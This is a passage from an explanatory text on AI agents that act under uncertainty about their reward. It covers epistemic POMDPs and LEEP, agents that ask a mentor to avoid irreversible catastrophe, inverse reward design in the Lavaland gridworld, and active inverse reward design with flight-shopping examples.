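Suppose the agent can ask what w is before it sets off and will get a truthful answer. It will take route A if w is +1 or 0 and route B if w is −1. Its expected reward is then (0.6 − 0.4 − 0.8)/3 = −0.2, compared with −0.4 without the answer. An agent that maximises expected reward should therefore ask if asking reduces its reward by less than 0.2. This is one way the spread of the belief affects even a risk-neutral agent, which would have no reason to ask if it were certain that w was 0.

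An agent that follows the worst-case rule is very cautious, but it has no reason to ask either. In the worst case the answer is −1, and the agent then takes route B for −0.8, as it would have done without asking. It will therefore not give up any reward for information that could save it a detour in two cases out of three.

### Learning during the test

An agent may also learn from what happens in the test environment. Ghosh and colleagues showed how much this can matter using a guessing game based on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent sees a picture and guesses its category, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. It keeps guessing for the same picture until it is right, which ends the episode, or reaches the limit of 20 guesses.

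During training, the best policy is to name the correct category immediately. The picture determines the category, so this policy needs no memory or randomness. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They gave it an example of every possible guess for every training picture, so poor exploration could not explain a failure. On new pictures, the agent named the category it considered most likely and kept naming it even when it was wrong. The researchers compared this agent with one that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that went through the categories from most to least likely. All three performed equally well in training, but the DQN agent did worst on new pictures.

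Suppose an agent has up to 20 guesses to name what a picture shows, and loses a point for each wrong guess. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the picture shows a T-shirt and a 20% chance that it shows a coat. If it always says "T-shirt", it loses 20 points in a fifth of cases, or 4 points on average. If it switches to "coat" after a mistake, it loses only 0.2 points on average. An agent that cannot remember its guesses has to randomise. Ghosh and colleagues derived that it should name each category with a probability proportional to the square root of its belief, which here means 2/3 for "T-shirt" and 1/3 for "coat". It then loses about 0.8 points on average.

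Ghosh and colleagues describe the general problem as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the whole state. In the guessing game, the agent sees the whole picture but does not know which of the many labelling rules that fit the training pictures is true. The researchers treat the true rule as a hidden part of the state, just as the robot zookeeper does not observe which of its possible MDPs it is in. They call this an *epistemic POMDP* because the agent lacks the evidence to identify the full state. The best policy in a POMDP usually relies on memory and sometimes takes an action just to gain information. Standard training in a fully visible environment does not teach the agent to do either. In a maze, for example, a trained agent that wrongly tries to walk through a wall will keep trying.

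Ghosh and colleagues also used the epistemic POMDP to show that an agent should not act only on the most probable candidate environment. Suppose an action earns 1 in 99% of the candidate environments and −199 in the rest, while the alternative always earns 0. Always taking the action is the optimal policy in 99% of the candidates, but it earns an average of −1 per step across all of them. An agent that picks between the two at random averages −0.5. An agent that plans with the mean reward does not take the action, because its mean of −1 is lower than the alternative's 0.

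The best choice may even be an action that is optimal under none of the candidate rewards. Suppose two rewards are equally likely. One action earns 1 under the first and −2 under the second, another earns the reverse, and waiting earns 0 under both. Each risky action averages −0.5, so an agent without memory should wait, even though waiting is not optimal under either reward. An agent that sees and remembers what it earns could instead try one risky action once, and would then know which to take from then on.

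An agent that adds the same amount of randomness everywhere does worse than one that knows where it is unsure. Ghosh and colleagues use a tree in which the agent turns left or right at each level, and the goal is at either the far left or the far right of the bottom row. An agent without memory should choose at random at the top and then keep turning the same way, which reaches the goal in half of its attempts. In a tree with ten levels, an agent that also turns the other way 10% of the time at each lower level succeeds in only about 19% of attempts.

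### An algorithm based on the epistemic POMDP

An exact belief over environments is impractical to compute for video games, so LEEP, the algorithm Ghosh and colleagues derived, uses an ensemble of four policies. Each policy trains on its own random sample of the training levels, drawn with replacement, so each has somewhat different evidence. Training penalizes each policy for deviating too far from the combined policy.

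To combine the policies, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of them gives to each action and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, if the only actions are left and right, and one policy goes left with probability 0.9 while another goes right with probability 0.8, the combined policy goes left 53% of the time. The agent therefore randomises when the policies disagree, but acts decisively when they agree. Ghosh and colleagues gave the penalty a theoretical basis by proving that the combined policy does well on the sampled environments if each policy does well on its own sample and a single policy can imitate them all.

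With the usual 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO, a standard algorithm that also encourages some randomness, on new levels of three Procgen games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and about the same on a fourth, BigFish. These scores are averages over five runs. LEEP's training scores were equal or higher in all four games, and the gap between its training and test scores was smaller. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test score fell during training and ended below that of the untrained, random policy. LEEP's test score did not collapse this way.

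Part of the gain came from having several policies. An ensemble without the penalty beat PPO in Maze but did not match LEEP. Averaging the policies' probabilities worked less well than taking the highest. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies approximate a belief only crudely. The policies in LEEP also have no memory, so the agent can randomise when it is unsure but cannot rule out what has already failed.

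Like the zookeeper, the agent in these games is certain of its goal. An agent that is unsure of its reward has a harder problem, because the test environment may give it no feedback. When Alice's assistant books a red-eye, the airline's website confirms the booking whether or not she minds. Even with feedback, trial and error is only sensible if mistakes do little harm. A wrong guess about a T-shirt loses one point, but a robot that drives into lava can't try again.

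### Asking a mentor

If mistakes can be permanent, no agent is guaranteed to do well on its own. Consider an agent with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing it has seen indicates which is which, and it cannot try one and then go back. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They and several other researchers have studied a solution in which a mentor can show the agent what to do.

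In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when it helps an agent to ask a mentor for help. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who demonstrates the action she would take. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm of any kind. The agent never observes these probabilities, and its aim is to keep their product high over all T rounds. This is demanding, because an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a thousand rounds. The regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T rounds minus the agent's. The goal is for both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows.

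Their guarantee rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. The other is *local generalisation*, which says that advice for one input is nearly as good for a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action a, then for all inputs x and x′

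|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

for some constant L. The algorithm itself is fairly simple. It keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might have, and lowers the weights of those that disagree with her answers. Normally the agent acts on a policy drawn according to these weights. But if the input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the same action, the agent asks. It also asks now and then at random, to keep learning. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits how dangerous any one mistake can be.

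If n numbers describe each input, the regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and factors that do not depend on T. With a million rounds and n = 1, the bounds are 0.01 on regret and 100,000 on questions, or one question in every ten rounds. With n = 10, they are about 0.52 and 720,000, so the agent could be asking most of the time and the bound on its regret would still be weak. A camera image has thousands of numbers. The theorem establishes that an agent can eventually become both safe and independent, but for realistic inputs its bounds become useful only after a very large number of rounds.

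Plaut and colleagues also proved that the guarantee fails if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. For example, inputs might range from 0 to 1, with the range divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe. The other action carries a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the edges of the section to 0.00005 in the middle. Nearby inputs then have similar risks, as local generalisation requires, but the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the next. An agent that asks only a few hundred questions in a million rounds has to guess almost everywhere. About half its guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of 0.000025, so the agent has about a four in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe, whereas the mentor is certain to avoid it.

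The agent does no better without local generalisation. If every departure from the mentor's action is fatal, the agent must never make a mistake, and Plaut and colleagues proved that no algorithm can ensure this while asking few questions, even for simple classes of policies. Local generalisation is probably the harder assumption to satisfy in practice, because distance does not always reflect similarity. If the agent's sensors do not distinguish the third terrain from dirt, the distance between them is zero and the agent will cross without asking.

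The 2025 sequel extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the gap between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier work judged the agent only by the states it reached, so an agent that fell into "Hell" counted as a success because every action there was equally bad. Under the stricter measure, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring other factors. Both therefore become negligible per step, but slowly if n is large. The algorithm also has to compute distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues liken this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

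Both guarantees use the mentor's judgement in place of a prior over rewards, so the agent only has to recognise when it is in an unfamiliar situation. Both papers measure regret against the mentor rather than the best possible policy, so if the mentor is careless, the agent will be too.

### Caution and good surprises

An agent with no mentor may still be able to abstain. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that can abstain for a reward of 0 or follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to be worthwhile for a fully familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input. They gave an algorithm that acts only on inputs within a trusted distance and stops acting where the evidence already indicates harm. If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, its average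 regret per round approaches zero. But an agent that always acts in the first round, as many standard algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough.

This approach has a limit that applies to all cautious rules. Suppose every input is at distance T from anything familiar, where T is also the number of rounds. The policy might earn 1 every time or lose LT − 1 every time, and the agent cannot tell which without trying it. One attempt may lose about as much as all the rounds together could earn. But if the agent always abstains and the policy was good, it misses a total reward of T. Liaw and Plaut proved that no algorithm can keep the average regret low in both cases.

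The standard objection to worst-case rules is that they avoid good novelties along with bad ones. Brown and colleagues mention a robot that refuses to cross a patch of red flooring because it might be lava, and a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. In the terrain example, the worst-case agent loses 1.4 on every trip if w is really +1. Since it never enters the cell, it never gets evidence that it is wrong, so the losses continue. A moderately cautious rule, such as CVaR over a large part of the belief, reduces this loss but accepts more risk.

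Liaw and Plaut justify this caution by pointing out that a single action can do unlimited damage but rarely brings unlimited benefit. The argument is strong for surgical robots but weak for vacuum cleaners, which can do little damage. It also applies only if the agent can safely do nothing, which isn't true of a car in the middle of a motorway.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) combines caution with a mentor, and the caution comes from the agent's prior instead of its decision rule. The agent maximises expected reward. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain and a great deal to lose from trying anything new. The same approach works in the terrain example. If the agent gives a probability of 0.1% to w = −1000 and splits the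 rest equally among the original three weights, the mean of w falls to −1. Route A is then worth −1.4 on average, so an agent that plans with the mean takes route B.

The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving the lowest reward forever is enough to trigger this. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if L is large enough, the agent's own plans will never be the first to cause any event that a short computer program can recognise. Each additional bit of program length doubles the L required. They also proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step, while asking for help ever more rarely. No computer could run this agent, because its prior covers every computable environment.

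Ebtekar and Cohen concede that their agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it cannot take some harmless actions. It may never reach outcomes that require more skill than any mentor has. More capable or adventurous mentors would let the agent do more, and Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using formal verification to establish that such mentors are safe. The guarantee requires that the mentors never cause the catastrophe themselves, even when they take over in a situation that the agent has created.

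## Inverse reward design and the Lavaland experiments

All of these decision rules start from a belief about the reward. Inverse reward design derives that belief from the reward function the designers have already written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated gridworld in which a robot first encounters lava in the test environment.

### From a written reward to a belief

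A designer who adjusts a reward function until the agent behaves well in training, as Alice did, probably ends up with a proxy that produces behaviour the true reward would also rate highly there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this into a likelihood:

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here w̃ is the proxy's weights, w is a candidate for the true weights, and M̃ is the training environment. The vector φ̃ lists how much of each feature the agent collects on average in M̃ when it follows the proxy, so w·φ̃ is the expected true reward of that behaviour if w is correct. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. She picks one at random if β is 0, and almost always picks one of the best if β is very large.

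Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The likelihood's normalising constant, Z(w), is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over all the proxies the designer could have written, where φ lists the features the agent would have collected under each proxy.

Suppose a training map has two routes to the target. One takes six steps on dirt, and the other takes four steps, two of them on grass. Each step costs 1, and each grass cell adds either −3 or 0, with equal prior probability. The dirt route is worth −6 in both cases, while the grass route is worth −10 or −4. The designer can choose between two proxies, one for each route, and she writes the one that sends the robot over dirt. With β = 0.5, the likelihoods are

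grass = −3: e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) = 0.88

grass = 0: e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻²) = 0.27

The probability that grass is worth −3 therefore rises from 50% to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or 77%. With β = 2 it would rise to 98%.

The numerators are equal because the dirt route contains no grass, so all the information comes from the denominators, which depend on what else the designer could have written. If she didn't mind grass, she would probably have chosen the other proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret language. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red will usually infer that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said so.

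If a lava cell adds either −10 or 0, again with equal probability, both values stay at 50%, because neither route crosses lava.

### Two approximations

Z(w) is easy to compute for two proxies, but a designer can usually choose from infinitely many. For each proxy, the agent has to solve a planning problem to find out which features it would collect. Standard sampling methods for Bayesian inference can ignore a constant that is the same for every w, but Z(w) varies with w, so it doesn't cancel. Statisticians call such a likelihood "doubly intractable".

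The first approximation, Sample-Z, replaces the full set of proxies with N randomly drawn ones:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σ exp(β w·φᵢ)

The agent plans once with each sampled proxy to find its feature counts φᵢ, and can then reuse them for every candidate. The extra term contains φ_w, the feature counts the agent would collect if it optimised the candidate w itself. (Some versions of the paper misprint this term.) Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests why adding it helped in practice. The largest term tends to dominate a sum of exponentials, and no behaviour scores higher under w than the optimal behaviour for w. In the grass example, if all the sampled proxies happened to send the robot over dirt, the agent would learn nothing about grass without the extra term.

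The other approximation, MaxEnt-Z, sums over the paths the robot could take instead of the proxies the designer could write. With a uniform prior, it gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ [exp(w·φ̃) / Σ exp(w·φ(ξ))]^β

where the sum runs over all paths ξ in the training environment. The expression in brackets is the likelihood that a common model in inverse reinforcement learning assigns to a demonstration with feature counts φ̃. Raising it to the power β has the same effect as observing β such demonstrations. The agent works out what the proxy would make it do in training, treats the result as a set of demonstrations by the designer, and infers her reward from them. In the example, this gives a probability of 74% that grass is worth −3, close to the exact 77%.

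This version reduces the proxy to the behaviour it produces, so it has the same ambiguities as inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not find the reduction surprising, because they regard a proxy as only a statement about which behaviour is good in the training environment.

### How the training environment shapes the belief

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim that the agent's uncertainty about the reward should depend on the environment for which the designer wrote it. Suppose the training map had offered a choice between the six dirt steps and a three-step route that crosses one lava cell. The designer writes a proxy with no penalty for lava, and the robot takes the short route. This route earns −3 if lava is really worth 0 and −13 if it is worth −10. With β = 0.5, the probability that lava is harmless rises from 50% to 97%. The proxy's zero weight on lava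 is strong evidence here because the designer saw the robot cross lava, and it would be no evidence if she had never seen any.

The agent therefore has to know how its reward was chosen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that it knows the training environment, the set of proxies the designer could have chosen, and how she expected the agent to behave under each. If the agent wrongly believed that the training maps contained lava, it would take her failure to account for lava as a sign that she considered it acceptable.

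*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models the proxy as a random quantity that depends on the true reward, but assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. An agent that applied this assumption to its training environment would interpret a zero weight on lava the same way whether or not the designer had ever seen lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also write that two reward functions should count as equally likely if they would produce similar behaviour in training. Their formula does this for rewards that differ only in features absent from training, but not in general. If each grass cell added −1.5, the dirt route would still be better, with a total reward of −6 against −7. But the likelihood of the designer's proxy would be only 0.62, compared with 0.88 if each grass cell added −3. The likelihoods differ because the model assumes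 that designers make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so a proxy that works well is evidence that the designer has strong preferences. That seems plausible, but the robot's behaviour in training cannot confirm it.

### The design of Lavaland

Lavaland has four types of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. The robot moves one cell at a time in any of the four compass directions. The true reward is highest when the robot reaches the target quickly and avoids grass and lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generated random maps in which neighbouring cells tended to have the same terrain. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps added 5% lava and kept the ratio of dirt to grass the same, at 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass.

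There were four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot observes | The problem in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator per terrain, including lava | Training gave no information about the weight of lava |
| Reward hacking | Three indicators from each of two sensors | The sensors disagree about lava |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell | Lava produces unfamiliar numbers |
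| Classifier features | 50 numbers per cell, which a classifier turns into a label for the proxy | The classifier has no label for lava |

In the reward-hacking condition, both sensors identify grass, dirt and target correctly throughout training. In the test, one sensor, say the first, reads lava as the target, and the other reads it as grass. Suppose the proxy gives a weight of 1 to the first sensor's target reading and 0 to the second's. The two readings always matched in training, so only the sum of their weights mattered. Weights of 0 and 1, or −1 and 2, would have produced the same behaviour. Under these three candidates, a lava cell earns 1, 0 or −1 (ignoring the grass reading), while a real target always earns 1. A literal agent, which maximises the proxy, may therefore head for the lava if it is closer, while an agent that plans for the worst case goes to the real target.

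These two conditions are unrealistic because the robot has convenient indicators for everything that matters. In the other two, the robot does not observe the terrain type directly. For each cell, it sees 50 numbers drawn from a normal distribution specific to that cell's terrain type. The designer wants to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and she forgets that lava might exist. In the raw-observations condition, a linear regression fitted to 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains predicts these rewards from the 50 numbers. In the classifier condition, a classifier labels each cell as grass, dirt or target, and the proxy gives the reward for that label.

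Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a literal agent with agents that used either the Sample-Z or the MaxEnt-Z version of inverse reward design. They measured the fraction of test runs in which the robot touched lava.

### What the robots did

The agents using inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal agent in both conditions with terrain indicators. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the rates only as a bar chart, with a scale that extends to 40% for these two conditions and 80% for the two without indicators. They didn't state the exact rates or how many runs they made. They described avoidance as reliable in the simple problems, but drew no conclusion about which of the two approximations was better. They considered it important that the same inference dealt with both side effects and reward hacking, two different consequences of a misspecified reward.

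With raw observations, the results were about the same as with indicators, even though neither the designer nor the robot had a concept of lava. The rewards of three terrains put only about three constraints on 50 weights, plus some weaker ones from variation between cells of the same terrain. Many weightings therefore fit the designer's proxy about equally well, and some of them penalise the numbers that lava produces, so a worst-case planner avoids lava cells. The method relies on lava looking different from the other terrains. If lava produced the same numbers as dirt, all plausible weightings would treat it as dirt.

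All the agents did much worse with classifier features. The literal agent had trouble because the classifier labels each cell separately, and one lava cell mislabeled as the target is enough to attract the robot. If a test map has five lava cells and the classifier labels each as the target with probability 1/3, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is mislabeled this way is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%.

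The agents with inverse reward design had a different problem, because their candidate rewards were weighted sums of the 50 raw numbers, while the designer's proxy depended on labels, which change abruptly at the boundary between two classes. A weighted sum cannot reproduce such jumps exactly. The agents therefore had to infer a linear reward that led to roughly the same behaviour as the proxy, and estimate how uncertain that reward was. This was much easier with raw observations, where the proxy was itself a weighted sum. The classifier condition is thus a case of misspecification, but a fairly mild one, since the designer's intended rewards for the three familiar terrains were the same in both conditions.

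### Taking the worst case at every step

To apply the worst-case rule, the agents drew a set of weight vectors from the posterior and judged each path by the least favourable ones. Hadfield-Menell notes that this resembles value at risk, because the minimum of a random sample lies near a low percentile of the distribution. With 19 samples, it lies at the 5th percentile on average. An agent that draws more samples will therefore be more cautious, even with the same posterior.

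There are two ways to apply the rule. The agent can look for the one weight vector that is worst for the path as a whole, or it can choose the worst vector separately at each step:

whole path: max over ξ of min over i of Σ wᵢ·φ(s)

each step: max over ξ of Σ min over i of wᵢ·φ(s)

The sums run over the states s on the path ξ. Suppose a path crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, both new to the agent, and the agent has sampled two weight vectors. Lava is worth −1 and ice +2 under one vector, and the values are reversed under the other. The path as a whole earns +1 under both, so it looks safe. If the agent takes the worst case at each step, the path scores −1 − 1 = −2. The step-by-step rule is more pessimistic because it combines parts of different rewards into one that may not be in the sample.

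In preliminary tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that taking the worst case at each step was substantially more robust than taking it over the whole path. They suspected that this was a side effect of representing the belief by a limited number of samples. The whole-path rule protects the agent only if a single weight vector is pessimistic about every dangerous type of cell. Suppose there are ten unfamiliar types, and a randomly drawn vector is pessimistic about each with probability 1/2, independently. Only one vector in 1,024 is pessimistic about all ten, so a sample of 100 contains such a vector only about 9% of the time. The per-step rule needs only one pessimistic vector for each type, and the sample almost certainly includes one for every type. With better inference, the per-step rule might therefore lose some of its advantage but would still be more pessimistic.

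### The need for a reference point

A worst-case rule can also give different answers depending on where the designer happened to put the zero of the reward scale. Suppose the agent has two candidate rewards, X and Y, and must choose between two paths:

| | Reward X | Reward Y | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Path B | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Path A relative to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path B relative to A | −1 | 2 | −1 |

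With the original numbers, the agent chooses path B. If it measures each path's reward relative to path A's, it chooses path A, even though the difference between the paths is unchanged under each reward function. An agent that maximises expected reward would choose path B either way.

The posterior gives no guidance on where to put the zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it stays the same if one adds a constant to any feature for all paths in training, because the change multiplies the numerator and the normalising constant by the same factor. They therefore subtracted a reference value cᵢ from each candidate's score and tried three choices for it:

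- **The initial state.** Every candidate gives the starting position a value of zero. If the agent is very unsure about its reward, it tends to stay where it is.
- **The training behaviour.** The reference is what the candidate would pay for the average features that the agent collected in training. An unsure agent then tries to behave as it did there.
- **All available paths.** The reference is the logarithm of Σ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) over all paths ξ, which adjusts for how much reward a candidate makes available. Since the best paths dominate this sum, the rule comes close to minimax regret.

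The training behaviour worked best as the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attributed this to the similarity between the training and test maps. With only 5% lava, the robot could usually find a path much like the ones it had taken in training. The researchers expected the best reference point to vary with the situation. On a map with lava on every route, for example, no path would resemble the training behaviour.

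Hadfield-Menell suggests that the reference point would not matter with perfect inference, because the symmetries of the posterior would cancel out. But in the example with paths A and B, the agent knows both candidates exactly and its choice still changes with the reference point, so better inference alone may not solve the problem.

The preliminary tests compared all six combinations of the two worst-case rules and the three reference points in the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions. The main experiment then used the best combination, so its results in those two conditions may slightly overstate how well the method performs.

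### What the experiments leave open

The main experiment measured whether robots touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. It did not measure how much reward the cautious robots gave up by taking longer routes, which test regret would include. It also had no unexpected features that were beneficial. The robot would have avoided a pot of gold for the same reason it avoided lava, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that it would need to ask the designer follow-up questions to tell the two apart. Mindermann and colleagues later developed a version of the method in which the robot asks such questions.

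The method also needs its candidate rewards to include the true reward or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it would probably fail if the robot observed each terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. In their illustrations, the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Pure yellow on a screen mixes full red and full green, so if the reward is a weighted sum of the three colours, the target is worth exactly as much as grass and lava together. Such a reward cannot penalise both grass and lava and still make the target attractive.

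This requirement is stricter for an agent that will act somewhere new. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, point out that the agent's belief has to include the true reward, not just one that leads to the right behaviour in training. In their example, a flight assistant has learned two conflicting rewards for Alice. One penalises each dollar by 1 and each hour by 9, and the other swaps these penalties. If the only flights are a nine-hour one for $1 and a one-hour one for $9, each is best under one of the rewards. But if there is also a five-hour flight for $2, Alice may well prefer it. It is best if dollars and hours matter equally, but neither reward would select it.

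The Lavaland experiments also used only one simple model of how designers make mistakes. It treats errors as random, whereas a real designer may keep making the same mistake. If the model is wrong, collecting more evidence does not necessarily help. Suppose Alice tells a household robot that she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Every candidate reward fits either her words or her actions badly, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that if the robot multiplies the two likelihoods, the resulting posterior is likely to be meaningless.

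Krasheninnikov and colleagues' own method, multitask inverse reward design, looks for rewards compatible with behaviour "in between" what the two sources support. In a toy environment, it struck a good balance between keeping many rewards possible and giving the agent enough information to act. A variant was more likely to include the true reward but gave the agent less information about what to do. They argue that some such trade-off is unavoidable. An agent that relies more on what its sources agree on has less protection if both are wrong.

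### Human designers in Lavaland

The 2017 experiments did not involve any human designers. In the conditions with terrain indicators, the researchers drew the proxy at random, and in the others they set the intended rewards themselves. Hadfield-Menell reports a later study in which 30 people recruited online wrote rewards for a version of Lavaland with five terrains and diagonal moves. The study used an extension of the method from *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), in which the designer writes a separate proxy for each of several training environments. The agent treats the proxies as independent pieces of evidence and multiplies their likelihoods:

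P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × Π P(w̃ᵢ | w, M̃ᵢ)

Each participant worked with five maps, none of which contained every terrain. On each map, they saw the path the true reward would produce and adjusted sliders for the weights until the robot followed it. They did this once with a separate proxy for each map and once with a single proxy for all five. Hadfield-Menell then measured regret on 100 new random maps.

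Separate proxies led to significantly lower regret than a single proxy and took participants less time. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the separate proxies 5.49 on average for speed and ease of use, compared with 2.35 for the single proxy. Applying inverse reward design to the single proxy led to less regret than following it literally, but the separate proxies still did better. All participants wrote the separate proxies first, when they had less practice, which may have put this approach at a slight disadvantage.

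This study gives stronger evidence than the simulations in one respect, because it measures regret and uses proxies that people wrote. But participants could see the correct path and had to match it, which nearly guaranteed the method's central assumption that the proxy works well in training. The agent also planned with the posterior mean instead of the worst case, so its lower regret reflects a better estimate of the weights. The study did not test whether the agent's remaining uncertainty helped it.

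## Asking the designer questions in one environment or many

The robots in Lavaland could only interpret what the designer had already written. An agent that can ask questions may be able to resolve its doubts instead of working around them. Mindermann and colleagues added questions to inverse reward design and called the result active inverse reward design. In each round, the designer sees a few candidate reward functions and picks the one that produces the best behaviour in the training environment. The agent then updates its belief as in inverse reward design, except that it treats these candidates as the only proxies the designer could have written.

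### What a second-best flight reveals

Alice's flights show why it helps to restrict her choice. Suppose her first search returned three flights, which score as follows under her true weights of −1 per dollar, −5 per stop and −3 for a red-eye:

| Price | Stops | Red-eye | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | Yes | −14 |
| $7 | 0 | Yes | −10 |
| $8 | 1 | No | −13 |

If Alice can write any reward function, she ends up with one that picks the $7 flight. But with the other weights as they are, this flight is the best of the three for any red-eye weight between 0 and −6, so her choice hardly narrows that weight down. In the next search, the assistant has to choose between a $6 red-eye and an $8 daytime flight, both nonstop, so it needs to know whether avoiding a red-eye is worth more than $2 to her.

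Suppose the agent instead offers Alice two reward functions that both ignore stops. One penalises only price and picks the $6 flight. The other also subtracts 3 for a red-eye and picks the $8 flight. Neither picks the flight she wants, but she prefers the $8 flight to the $6 one. She would do so only if avoiding a red-eye was worth more than $2 to her, so her answer determines the right choice in the next search. This comparison works only because both reward functions have the wrong weight on stops. With the correct weight, both would pick the $7 flight, and Alice would have nothing to compare.

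Alice's answer is weaker evidence if she sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the agent knows her other weights and considers red-eye weights of 0 and −3 equally likely. With β = 0.5, the value Mindermann and colleagues used in their experiments, she has a 62% chance of picking the reward that penalises red-eyes if the weight is −3, and a 27% chance if it is 0. Her answer therefore raises the probability of −3 from 50% to 70%. If she had chosen among all three flights and picked the $7 one, the probability would have fallen to 47%, slightly in the wrong direction.

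Mindermann and colleagues also give a counting argument. A designer who never makes mistakes and always chooses from the same ten proxies can give at most ten different answers, and repeating the question adds nothing. If she compares the proxies two at a time, the agent can learn her complete ranking, which is one of about 3.6 million possible rankings.

### Choosing the question

The agent selects the query with the highest expected information gain:

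gain = H[w | query] − E over r of H[w | query, r]

Here w is Alice's answer, r is a candidate for the true reward drawn from the agent's current belief, and H is entropy. The first term measures how unsure the agent is about her answer, and the second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew her true reward. Subtracting the second term rules out questions that Alice would answer more or less at random, since the agent would find her answers hard to predict but learn nothing from them.

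If Alice never errs, the agent gains one bit by asking her to compare the $6 and $8 flights, the most a question with two answers can give. It gains zero bits by asking her to choose among all three flights, because she picks the $7 flight whether the red-eye weight is 0 or −3. With β = 0.5, the gains are only about 0.09 and 0.03 bits, so the agent would have to ask several such questions to become confident.

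There are about 75 million ways to choose a query of five reward functions from a pool of 100, so finding the best one takes a lot of computation. Mindermann and colleagues instead built each query one reward function at a time, always adding the one that increased the gain most, which takes only about 500 evaluations. Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so a pool of 100 is enough to contain most of the behaviours worth asking about.

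They also designed feature queries, in which Alice sets the weights of one to three features herself, for example with sliders, and the algorithm fixes the rest. This lets her choose from many reward functions without comparing them one by one. The fixed weights matter too, as the zero weight on stops did above. Optimising both which features she sets and the values of the fixed weights worked best, but optimising only the choice of features also worked well.

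### One training environment and a hundred tests

Mindermann and colleagues ran their experiments in two simulated domains. In flight shopping, each environment was a set of 100 flights, each described by 20 random numbers. In a navigation task called Chilly World, the agent moved around a ten-by-ten grid with walls and 20 objects, approaching "hot" objects and avoiding "cold" ones. The agent asked 20 questions about a single training environment. After each question, the researchers measured the agent's regret in 100 test environments, which had the same true reward but different flights or a different arrangement of objects.

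The true reward was normally one of a million candidates, few enough that the agent could compute its posterior exactly. A program that knew the true reward answered the questions, making random errors at the rate the agent assumed.

Active queries led to much lower test regret than random queries or plain inverse reward design, and often identified the true reward completely. The advantage over random queries grew over time, probably because a random query rarely addresses the little uncertainty that is left. Plain inverse reward design remained "too uncertain to generalize well". Building queries step by step worked as well as searching through 10,000 random ones.

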